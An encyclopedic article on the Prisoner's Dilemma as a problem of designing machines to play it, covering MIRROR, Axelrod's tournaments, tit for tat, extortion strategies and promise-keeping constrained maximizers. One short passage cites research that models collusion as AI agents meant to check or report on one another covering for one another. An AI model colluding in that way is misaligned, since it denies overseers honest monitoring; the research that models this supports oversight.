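# Cooperating machines and promise-keeping machines in the Prisoner's Dilemma

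## The Prisoner's Dilemma and the choice of a machine to play it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both act unselfishly than if they both act selfishly. It is the standard simple model of failed cooperation in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Since the 1980s, some philosophers and computer scientists have also used it to work out what kind of machine one should build to play such a game with other machines.

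Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the prison story came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes each the same offer. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve medium terms. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for a minor charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

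### Why defection wins a single game

Points can stand in for prison terms, with more points meaning a better result. In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters: T = 3 for defecting alone (the "temptation"), R = 2 for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), P = 1 for mutual defection (the "punishment") and S = 0 for cooperating alone (the "sucker's payoff"). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma.

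If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets one more point by defecting in either case, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Row can reason this way without knowing whether Column is rational or what Column stands to gain. Column can reason in the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

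Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

Tossing coins does not help. Let Row cooperate with probability *p* and Column, independently, with probability *q*. Row's expected payoff is then

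2*pq* + 0·*p*(1 − *q*) + 3(1 − *p*)*q* + 1·(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* − *p*.

Row's own cooperation lowers Row's payoff by one point, and Column's cooperation raises it by two. Row controls only *p*. If *q* does not change with *p*, Row should set *p* to zero, which is the dominance argument again. The interesting question is whether *q* does stay fixed when *p* changes.

All this concerns a game played once, in which both players move at the same time. In a repeated game, the same two players meet round after round and see all earlier moves, so a player who defects now may face defection later. Repetition alone does not guarantee cooperation. If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, the tenth is in effect a single game, and both will defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first.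 This argument relies on strong assumptions, since each player must keep expecting rational play from a partner whose past moves contradict it. It also needs a known last round, so it does not apply if there is always some chance of another.

Theorists of the repeated game usually also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 2 and the average is 1.5, so two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

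### From choosing a move to choosing a player

Some theorists have never been satisfied with the conclusion that rational players should defect in a single game. In 1966 the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport argued roughly as follows. Both players are rational and face the same problem, so they will reach the same answer. The only possible results are therefore 2 each and 1 each, and a rational player should cooperate and get 2. The usual reply, which is still disputed, is that Row's choice does not cause Column's, so Row may as well defect and take the extra point.

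Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a way around it. He replaced the two people with computer programs and dropped the assumption that anybody is rational. In his imaginary tournament, programs play single games and cannot recognise individuals they have met before, but each program receives the text of its opponent's program as data before it moves. Entrants therefore choose which program to enter rather than which move to make.

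The two simplest entries ignore the opponent. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates and an unconditional defector always defects. If these were the only machines available, choosing a player would amount to choosing a move all over again: against a field in which a share *q* are unconditional cooperators, a cooperator averages 2*q* points a game and a defector 2*q* + 1. But Howard considered another machine, which he called MIRROR, and its whole rule fits into two lines:

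> If the partner's program is the same as this one, cooperate.
> Otherwise, defect.

Suppose Column is a MIRROR. If Row is an unconditional defector, Column defects and both get 1. If Row is also a MIRROR, both cooperate and get 2. The dominance argument holds Column's move fixed and compares two payoffs within one column of the table. That is the right comparison for simultaneous moves, because Column cannot respond to a move it has not seen. But Column can respond to Row's program, so changing that program may also change Column's move. The comparison is then between the diagonal outcomes, 1, 1 and 2, 2, and *q* in the formula depends on Row's program.

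Howard put five MIRRORs and five unconditional defectors into one tournament in which every machine plays every other once. Each defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR scores 2 points against each of the other four MIRRORs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. More generally, with *m* MIRRORs, each finishes *m* − 1 points ahead of each defector, however many defectors there are, so a single MIRROR ties with them.

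None of this refutes the dominance argument. When two MIRRORs meet, either would still get 3 instead of 2 if it alone defected. But a program that defected there would be a different program, and its partner would not have cooperated with it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) formalize the choice of programs as a second game built on the first, in which each original move becomes a constant program that ignores its input. Two unconditional defectors are still in equilibrium in the second game, but so are other pairs. Levine (2026) likewise writes in *Math for AI safety* that defection dominates the one-shot game if the players are opaque to each other, and that the game changes once they can read each other.

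Which machine a designer should build depends on the opponents it is likely to meet. MIRROR does well against other MIRRORs, but it defects against a program that differs from it by one extra space. Howard allowed that there may be no best program for all populations of opponents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the meaning of success is somewhat vague when any program can meet any other.

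Standard theory recommends another simple player, the straightforward maximizer, which takes the available move with the highest payoff each time it moves. In a single game with simultaneous moves it defects, just as an unconditional defector does. The two behave differently when the partner's move depends on theirs. Suppose a machine moves first, and its partner is known to copy that move. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so the straightforward maximizer cooperates, while the unconditional defector still defects and gets 1.

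A straightforward maximizer that moves second will answer cooperation with defection, because defecting gets it 3 and cooperating gets it 2. A partner that foresees this will not cooperate. David Hume described the same problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help with the harvest, but neither expects the favour to be returned, so both lose their crops. The straightforward maximizer makes no mistake at any move, but it gets 1 when 2 was possible because its partner can predict that it would defect and therefore doesn't cooperate.

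### Why philosophers and programmers both took it up

Philosophers were drawn to the subject by an old question, "Why be moral?" An answer that appeals to moral reasons will not move anyone who doubts that those reasons count, so some philosophers looked for an answer in self-interest. The Prisoner's Dilemma made this difficult because self-interest seems to favor exploiting a cooperative partner. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson wrote about programmed players in his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of the book, quotes his complaint that economists' standard account treats a rational choice as one made without constraints, and so "makes morality irrational by definition". If a machine that refrains from exploiting its partners ends up with more points, there is a reason for restraint that does not depend on morality.

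In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) set out to build moral robots that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, describes them as Prolog programs that can recognise each other's strategies before a single encounter. Each robot is a fixed procedure, which defines what kind of player it is.

Philipps, a legal philosopher, cared about the result because an agreement that no court will enforce has the same structure as the dilemma. Each party would gladly keep its side of the agreement but has reason to fear that the other will not. His example was plea bargaining in Germany, which went on although the law was not thought to permit it, so a judge could ignore the deal afterwards.

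Computer scientists took up the question partly for engineering reasons. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that autonomous agents which respond to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate as a group, so anyone who builds several of them has to deal with the dilemma. Programs also suited the theory unusually well. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated game. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality* (not Danielson's book of the same title) points out that this invitation assumed a program can specify everything relevant about a player, which is true if the player is a program but doubtful if the player is a real person. When a principle such as "cooperate with those who cooperate" is written as a program, anyone can see whether it produces a move against a given opponent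 or gets stuck.

According to the same entry, Danielson expected ethics to produce cooperation in a one-play dilemma, which game theorists consider impossible, and later writers expected less of ethics.

Cooperation between machines is not necessarily good, because the payoffs in the table cover only the two players' interests. In Tucker's story, the cooperators are two criminals keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to model collusion, in which AI agents that ought to check or report on one another cover for one another instead.

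### What a partner can go on

A machine's design can be worthwhile only through its effect on how the partner plays, and the partner can respond only to what it knows about the machine. The partner may know the machine's past moves, a promise the machine has made, or the design itself.

Past moves are available in a repeated game, or wherever somebody keeps a record. Tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournament, uses only these moves. It cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. However, different machines can produce the same record. For the first nine rounds of a ten-round game, a machine built to defect in the final round may look exactly like one built to cooperate throughout. One entrant in Axelrod's tournament, J. Graaskamp, still tried to infer design from behaviour. Howard reports that Graaskamp's program examined its opponent's first 56 moves for signs that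 it was playing its own twin.

Players can make promises before any move, so even strangers who will meet only once can use them. Philipps thinks that promises are the best way to induce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that threats work better in Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight at each other. Threatening to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma only gives the partner another reason to defect. But promises don't change the payoffs, so after two machines have promised to cooperate, each still gains a point by breaking its promise. A promise is therefore useful only if the partner has reason to believe it comes from a promise-keeping machine, one that carries out a commitment even when breaking it would earn it more points at that moment. David Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which forgoes the gain from exploiting partners it expects to cooperate, is the best-known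 attempt to describe a player that could deserve such trust.

The remaining possibility is that the partner sees the rule by which the machine will choose. Gauthier calls a player transparent if its intentions are completely visible to others. People are not transparent, but they can often predict one another, which makes them translucent. Firms or governments that have to deliberate in public may be even easier to predict. A program can be made fully transparent by showing its source code to the partner.

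Howard compares this with what biologists call the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and also disposes them to help anyone else who has one. A mutant that grows the beard but gives no help can exploit the others. A pledge has the same flaw, since a machine can make one without being disposed to keep it. In Howard's tournament, the rule that will pick a machine's move also serves as its label. The partner reads that rule directly, so there is no separate signal to fake, provided that the program the partner reads is the one that then runs.

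## Machines that answer past moves

A reciprocator is a cooperating machine that chooses its moves using only past moves, without access to its partner's program. Its rule takes the list of both players' moves so far and returns either the next move or a probability of cooperating. An unconditional cooperator could receive the same list but would cooperate regardless, whereas a reciprocator cooperates only if its partner's record is good enough.

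Most of the theory uses two such rules:

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and copies its partner's last move in every later round. Permanent retaliation cooperates until its partner defects, then defects in every round after that.

Tit for tat and permanent retaliation, which game theorists also call "grim trigger", play identically against a partner that never defects. After a single defection, tit for tat defects once and then goes back to cooperating if the partner does, while permanent retaliation never cooperates again.

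### How likely the next round has to be

Both rules give a self-interested partner a reason to cooperate only if there will probably be another round. If the game continues with probability *d* after each round, it lasts 1/(1 − *d*) rounds on average, which is two if *d* is 1/2 and ten if *d* is 0.9. A payoff *k* rounds ahead counts for only *d*<sup>*k*</sup> of its value, because that is the chance that the game lasts that long.

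A player facing a permanent retaliator can cooperate throughout and expect R + *d*R + *d*²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). Or it can defect now, collect T once, and get at best P in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − *d*) ≥ T + *d*P/(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Delaying the defection doesn't change this result, since the player faces the same comparison in every later round. No punishment is harsher than permanent retaliation, so below this threshold no other reciprocator can make cooperation the better choice either. Axelrod (2000) discusses this point in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*.

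Tit for tat leaves its partner another option. The partner can defect, cooperate once while tit for tat retaliates, and then defect again, for a sequence of T, S, T, S and so on. That is worth (T + *d*S)/(1 − *d*²), and steady cooperation is at least as good if

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is again 1/2 with the standard payoffs. Since tit for tat responds only to the last move, no more complicated pattern can beat all of these. Here is what a partner of tit for tat can expect over the whole game:

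| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 3.25 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | 20.00 | 12.00 | 15.79 |

In 1981 Axelrod proved the general result that if *d* exceeds both thresholds, a player whose partner uses tit for tat can do no better than to use it too. The thresholds are equal here only because of the payoffs. Axelrod's tournaments used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which put the thresholds at 1/2 and 2/3. With those payoffs and *d* = 0.6, permanent retaliation would keep a self-interested partner cooperating, but tit for tat would not.

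A high enough *d* makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two unconditional defectors are in equilibrium at any *d*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a "folk theorem" of repeated games, by which equilibria exist with every frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. So the theory alone doesn't single out tit for tat, which owes much of its reputation to the tournaments.

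### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament had 14 entries. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each game lasted 200 rounds. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that Axelrod ran the round robin five times to make the scores more reliable. Anatol Rapoport, who had argued in 1966 that rational players should cooperate, submitted the winning program, tit for tat.

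Axelrod published the results and invited new entries from computer hobbyists as well as academics. The second tournament had 63 programs. Entrants knew only that each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so *d* was about 0.997, far above both thresholds. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair. Tit for tat won again. Philipps reports that Danielson spent "the better part of a weekend" on a program he was sure would defeat it, but failed.

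Tit for tat can never outscore the partner it is playing, because it defects only after the partner has and so never defects more often. It still won Axelrod's tournaments because it got good results with many different partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other. Axelrod credited four properties: it is never the first to defect (he called this being "nice"), it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

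Permanent retaliation is also nice, and in theory its threat is the strongest. But it came 7th of the 14 entries in the first tournament and 52nd of the 62 submitted entries in the second, where it did worst of all 39 nice programs. Some opponents defected occasionally to test the response, and both sides then scored poorly for the rest of the game. The threat could not deter these opponents because they could not detect it beforehand. The derivation above assumes a partner that already knows which rule it is facing.

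### How much depended on the other entrants

No program is best against every set of opponents. A program does best by always defecting if all the others ignore past moves, and by always cooperating if all the others are permanent retaliators. Tit for tat's two victories could therefore be partly due to which other programs entered.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repetitions. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version of tit for tat, which checks every 25 moves whether its opponent seems random or hostile, won about 31%. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, but with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another.

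The field was also unusually cooperative, with programs cooperating in 75% of their moves on average. This was probably because the entrants had read about the first tournament and many had designed their programs to cooperate with tit for tat. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer programs, tit for tat still won most of the resulting tournaments. When they put all 63 into a field of 272, tit for tat was not among the top 16, and most of the leading programs came from a computer search rather than human design. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an earlier tournament with 176 programs, in which tit for tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

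In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. For example, when they split the original entrants into random groups and had the group winners play a final, the programs that had originally come second and sixth did considerably better than tit for tat.

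In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton won a tournament by taking advantage of its round-robin format. The team entered more than half of the 223 programs. Its helper programs recognised the intended winner by a coded sequence of opening moves, let it exploit them, and defected against everyone else. The MIRRORs in Howard's tournament also recognised their own kind, but the Southampton programs had to use moves to do so, and they would also let any outsider that happened to play the code exploit them.

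### Leaving a bad partner

Axelrod's players also had to stay with their partners until the end of the game. Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006), in *My Way or the Highway*, objected that animals tend to leave situations they find unpleasant, and that tit for tat looked so good partly because players couldn't leave. They simulated a machine called MOTH that always cooperates but leaves any partner that defects, whereas tit for tat stays and defects in return.

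In their simulation, players paired up at random and played for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round either player could end the partnership, and both then drew new partners from the unpaired players. After a fixed number of rounds, each type of player increased or decreased in proportion to its total score. Besides MOTH, the simulation included tit for tat, the two unconditional players and four other types that could leave, such as one that defects and leaves at once.

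Defectors did well when players had fewer than about four rounds before the scores were counted. Above ten rounds, MOTH and other players that opened with cooperation took over. In a smaller field of MOTH, tit for tat and the unconditional players, MOTH was already the most common type at four rounds and consistently beat tit for tat. Joyce and colleagues also introduced 5, 10 or 20 players each of MOTH and tit for tat into a population of 300 others. With 10 or 20 rounds, MOTH ended up roughly ten times as common as tit for tat. However, MOTH never quite eliminated unconditional defectors, while tit for tat, playing without MOTH, did so in games of more than 20 rounds. Leaving a partner had no penalty in this simulation, since a player that left had a new partner by the next round. MOTH should do less well where good partners are hard to find.

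Choosing partners can protect even machines that never retaliate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms considered a population of unconditional cooperators and defectors who learn from their payoffs whom to play with. Under the standard payoffs, both kinds end up choosing only cooperators. If the two kinds are equally common and each player picks one partner per round, a cooperator plays three games per round on average: one that it chose, one with a cooperator that chose it and one with a defector that chose it. It gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. Nobody picks a defector, so a defector plays only the game it chose and gets 3 points.

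### One mistaken move

So far every machine has made the move its rule prescribes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects (mistake) | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Payoffs (A, B) | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

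B copies A's mistake while A copies B's earlier cooperation, so the two keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 1.5 instead of 2. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a very long game, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, which also averages 1.5. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this long-run average, because the mistakes that would end a bad stretch become rarer too. Two permanent retaliators do even worse, since one mistake leaves both defecting for the rest of the game.

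The obvious remedy is to leave some defections unpunished. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and it cooperates after a defection with some probability *g*. If *g* is too high, partners score more by defecting. In a long game, an unconditional defector would average 3*g* + 1·(1 − *g*) = 1 + 2*g* against it. If *g* exceeds 1/2, that is more than the 2 the defector could get by cooperating. A partner that defects only once gains 1 point, then loses 2 with probability 1 − *g* through retaliation, so this also raises its expected score if *g* exceeds 1/2. In 1985 the political scientist Per Molander worked out the general limit on *g*. It equals one minus the larger of the two thresholds for *d*, so with Axelrod's payoffs it is 1/3.

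When *g* = 1/2, a mistaken defection between two generous players leads to only one further defection on average, because each player has a 50% chance of cooperating after the other defects.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and switches if it earned P or S. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it receives 3 and defects again, while its partner receives 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperation. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which machines made errors and new types kept appearing, 90% of runs reached steady mutual cooperation, and machines close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated more than nine-tenths of those runs. But the rule is easy to exploit. Against an unconditional defector, it cooperates every other round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2, as much as it could have earned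 by cooperating.

Knight and colleagues also reran Axelrod's second tournament with a 1% chance that each move would be flipped. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program came 10th, ahead of tit for tat. The new winner cooperated slightly less than the average player. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this was not quite a fair test of the original programs, whose designers would probably have made them more forgiving had they expected errors.

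### What a partner can impose

A player using tit for tat scores about as well as its partner, but how well they both score depends on the partner. This became clearer in 2012, when the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in an endlessly repeated game can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof.

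With the standard payoffs, a simple case can be worked out without determinants. If a machine cooperates in a share *x* of all rounds and its partner in a share *y*, the payoff formula for the single game still applies, so the machine averages 1 + 2*y* − *x* and the partner 1 + 2*x* − *y*. Tit for tat makes *x* equal to *y*, so both average 1 + *y*.

Some machines cooperate with probability 0.8 after their partner cooperates and never after their partner defects. In the long run, such a machine cooperates 0.8 times as often as its partner. If the partner cooperates in a fraction *y* of rounds, the machine averages 1 + 1.2*y* points and the partner 1 + 0.6*y*. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so the machine's gain over mutual defection is always twice its partner's. Press and Dyson called this extortion. A partner that wants as many points as possible should cooperate every time,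 which gives it 1.6 points and the extortioner 2.2. If the partner plays tit for tat, cooperation gradually dies out and both end up with 1. A reciprocator can therefore keep the other player from gaining more than it does, but can't make that player cooperate on equal terms.

The generous rule with *g* = 1/2 belongs to the same family. It makes *x* equal to 0.5 + 0.5*y*, so the partner averages exactly 2 whatever it does. The limit was 1/2 because at that value a partner neither gains nor loses by exploiting the machine.

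Extortion works poorly in larger populations, because extortioners that meet each other get only 1. In simulations by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, such strategies practically disappeared once the population exceeded ten. In a tournament of 19 strategies, a version of extortion came second to last, even though only one other strategy outscored its opponent in more matches. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first. Extortion can do better when there are only two players. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments in which people played against computer programs. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

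### Working out what kind of player the partner is

All these rules respond to moves without asking why the partner made them. A defection might be a mistake, a justified response to an earlier defection, or plain selfishness, and it would be useful to know which. In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, presented a machine that tries to find out. Their Bayesian Reciprocator chooses the move that maximizes

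its own payoff + *b* × the partner's payoff,

where *b* is the probability it assigns to the partner's having this same rule. It starts with *b* = 0.5 and spreads the rest over the other types of player in the simulation. After each move it works out how likely every type was to make that move, allowing for errors, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If cooperating costs 1 point and gives the partner 3, it cooperates as long as *b* is above 1/3. With the standard payoffs, *b* would have to be above 1/2.

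To interpret a defection, the machine also has to estimate what its partner thinks of it. If Alice withholds help from Bob at the outset, she is probably selfish, but if Bob withheld help from her first, she may just be reciprocating. This could lead to an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the regress by assuming that both players have seen the same moves, so each can work out what an outside observer would conclude.

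The Bayesian Reciprocator played in simulated populations of 100 against unconditional players, tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, an extortioner and a rule called Forgiver. More successful types tended to spread. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation broke down completely once more than 10% of moves were errors. With it, cooperation survived error rates two to three times as high, as well as shorter games and smaller benefits from cooperation. It was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. It forgives more readily as its confidence in its partner rises, whereas generous tit for tat forgives the same share of defections in every round.

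It did have a considerable advantage, because its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player it would meet. The designer of a machine for an unknown field has no such list, and the tournaments showed how much knowing the field can matter. Adaptive Pavlov won one anniversary tournament largely because its author had correctly guessed which programs other people would enter.

### Prudence or morality

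Danielson first discussed tit for tat as a rule that a self-interested player might adopt. In *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT* (1986), he found it remarkable that egoists should choose such an equitable rule. He let the programs from Axelrod's first tournament multiply over ten generations, once by an egoistic standard of success and once by a universal one. Tit for tat came first both times.

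*Artificial Morality* does not count this kind of reciprocity as moral. As Philipps reports the argument, cooperation in repeated play is only a mechanism of selfishness, and a moral rule must hold up in a single dilemma, where cooperating brings no future gain. The thresholds above support this argument. A straightforward maximizer that counts later rounds always chooses what earns it the most in total. If *d* is 0.9, it cooperates with tit for tat because that earns it 20 points rather than 12. If *d* falls to 0.2, it defects.

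Philipps accepts Danielson's approach but not his terminology. He regards reciprocity as one of the biological roots of morality and thinks it would be wrong to leave it out of moral discussion. Tit for tat is also not always prudent. When two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, the other would do better to let it pass whenever *d* is above 1/2, since retaliating starts the alternation that averages 1.5, but its rule requires it to retaliate. This doesn't answer Danielson's objection to reciprocity, because two players can also sustain cooperation with a rule that both defect permanently once either has defected. Neither can then gain by cooperating alone, so purely selfish players could follow that rule at every step.

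The Bayesian Reciprocator is harder to classify. It values its partner's payoff, so it will cooperate with a partner it trusts even if there is no next round. But it needs past moves to decide whom to trust. In related simulations, where the payoffs changed between interactions and players saw only their own games, selfish players displaced it whenever a pair met fewer than three times.

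## Machines that keep promises

A reciprocator has no past moves to respond to when it plays a stranger only once. A promise can help there only if it comes from a promise-keeping machine, one that keeps its word even when breaking it would bring a higher payoff at that moment.

A promise-keeping machine can be written as a program that takes its own commitments as an input. If it has promised to cooperate on some condition, and the condition holds, it cooperates without comparing the payoffs again. Promise-keeping is a disposition, a fact about what the machine would do in a range of situations, so a single kept promise is weak evidence of it. In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) describes straightforward maximizers, which also keep promises, but only when doing so gives them the highest payoff. If each machine has promised to cooperate when its partner does, and the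 partner cooperates in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the promise-keeping machine cooperates while the straightforward maximizer defects.

### What one machine can promise another

Promise Theory began in 2004 as a way to describe software agents that manage computers in data centres without central control. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, defines an intention as the selection of one of several possible courses of action, and a promise as an intention that an agent has shared with another. Neither requires free will or intelligence, so by this definition a door handle also makes promises.

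The theory's basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. Row can promise to cooperate, but it cannot promise mutual cooperation, because that also depends on Column. A promise obliges nobody to do anything in return, and it has an effect only if the receiver has promised to accept what is offered and both agents keep their promises. To promise "I will cooperate if you do", Row must also promise to act on Column's cooperation. Burgess builds contracts out of loops of such conditional promises, which each party can inspect before agreeing to the whole.

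This definition does not make an agent keep its word. Agents can promise more than they can deliver, by accident or on purpose, and Burgess puts the risk on the receiver, who could have arranged for another supplier. The theory also assumes that nobody can observe an agent's interior. The receiver has to judge the agent by its record, and the less it trusts the agent, the more often it has to check. This does not help strangers playing a single game, who have no record to judge by. Gauthier assumes instead that a partner can see at least something of the agent's disposition.

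A promise, unlike a prediction, can change a machine's move. A promise-keeping machine cooperates in some games where it would have defected if it had promised nothing. When a straightforward maximizer truthfully announces that it will defect, it is only predicting its move, since it would have defected without the announcement.

Threats affect moves in some games, but the obvious threat in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, "If you defect, so will I," needs no special disposition, because defecting against a defector yields 1 point instead of 0. A machine that keeps the promise "If you cooperate, so will I" gives up a point.

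An enforced contract removes the gain from breaking an agreement. If a court fined a lone defector 2 points, defecting would yield 1 point instead of 3, and a straightforward maximizer would keep the agreement. Mintoff's version of the dilemma excludes such contracts by definition. Neither player can make itself unable to defect, as Odysseus made himself unable to follow the Sirens by having himself tied to the mast, and no available incentive makes cooperation yield more than defection.

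Changing the machine's preferences is harder to tell apart from promise-keeping. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, found that Gauthier's writing mixes two accounts of the disposition. In one, it is a permanent mechanism that makes the player cooperate whatever the player prefers at the time. In the other, the player acquires a new preference for cooperating with partners who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gain from exploiting them. Suppose this preference adds 1.5 points to the value of cooperating with a suitable partner. Cooperation is then worth 3.5 and defection 3, so the player cooperates simply by maximizing and no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with that partner.

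With the standard payoffs, both players make the same moves. But if the temptation rises from 3 to 10, the player with the new preference defects, while the one with the mechanism still cooperates. MacIntosh thinks the preference account suits Gauthier better, because a person forced to cooperate by a mechanism is hardly acting voluntarily. That bears on whether keeping the promise is rational when the time comes. But the definition of a promise-keeping machine fits the mechanism account, since a program whose rule the designer has fixed in advance is literally a mechanism.

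### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Gauthier gave his best-known definition of the constrained maximizer in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, and Mintoff examines it clause by clause. Under one clause, the player is prepared to join a joint plan only if it would give her at least what she would get if everybody acted individually, and close to what a fair bargain would give her. Under the other, she acts on such a plan if, given how likely she thinks the others are to do their part, she expects to get more than she would if nobody cooperated.

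In the standard dilemma, the fair bargain is mutual cooperation. If a constrained maximizer estimates that its partner will cooperate with probability *x*, cooperating earns it 2*x* points on average. Mutual defection earns it 1 point, so it cooperates if *x* is above 1/2 and otherwise defects. A straightforward maximizer compares those 2*x* points with what it would get by defecting now, which is always one point more, so it defects.

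Gauthier's constrained maximizer acts on the bargain that both players would have struck, even if neither has promised anything, unless it expects its partner to defect. If two constrained maximizers agree to cooperate, each keeps its side for as long as it expects the other to, and forgoes the extra point it could gain by defecting. A constrained maximizer is therefore a promise-keeping machine for promises of the form "I will if you will", though not for unconditional ones.

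### The argument for transparent players

Gauthier considers two opposing arguments and rejects the one for straightforward maximization. That argument applies dominance reasoning to dispositions: if the partner cooperates with some fixed probability *x*, a constrained maximizer can never do better than a straightforward one. Gauthier objects that *x* is not fixed, because a partner who can see what kind of player it faces will respond to that.

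His own argument rests on these premises:

1. The rational disposition to have is the one that gives its owner the highest expected payoff.
2. The only candidates are straightforward and constrained maximization.
3. Every player can see every other player's disposition.
4. Two constrained maximizers who meet will cooperate, and in every other pairing both players defect.
5. A share *r* of possible partners are constrained maximizers, and this share stays the same whichever disposition the player has.

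A straightforward maximizer then scores 1 against every opponent. A constrained maximizer scores 2 against its own kind and 1 against the rest, so it averages 2*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*. It therefore does better whenever *r* is above zero. When *r* is zero the two tie, as a single MIRROR did with the defectors in Howard's tournament.

The argument compares only two candidates. As Mintoff observes, it can show at most that constrained maximization beats the other, and a machine that also exploited unconditional cooperators might beat both. Mintoff expected some non-maximizing disposition to remain rational when more candidates were considered and dispositions were less visible, but did not expect it to be Gauthier's.

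Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because it doesn't follow from the definition of a constrained maximizer. Two constrained maximizers could recognize each other as such and still each give the other only a 40% chance of cooperating. Cooperating would then be worth 0.8 to each, less than the 1 from mutual defection, so both would defect, and each would have been right to doubt the other. Mintoff compares them to two people who each wait for the other to make the first move. A designer could tell the machine to cooperate with constrained maximizers instead of with likely cooperators, but that would define a constrained maximizer in terms of itself. Later writers tried to write programs that avoid this problem.

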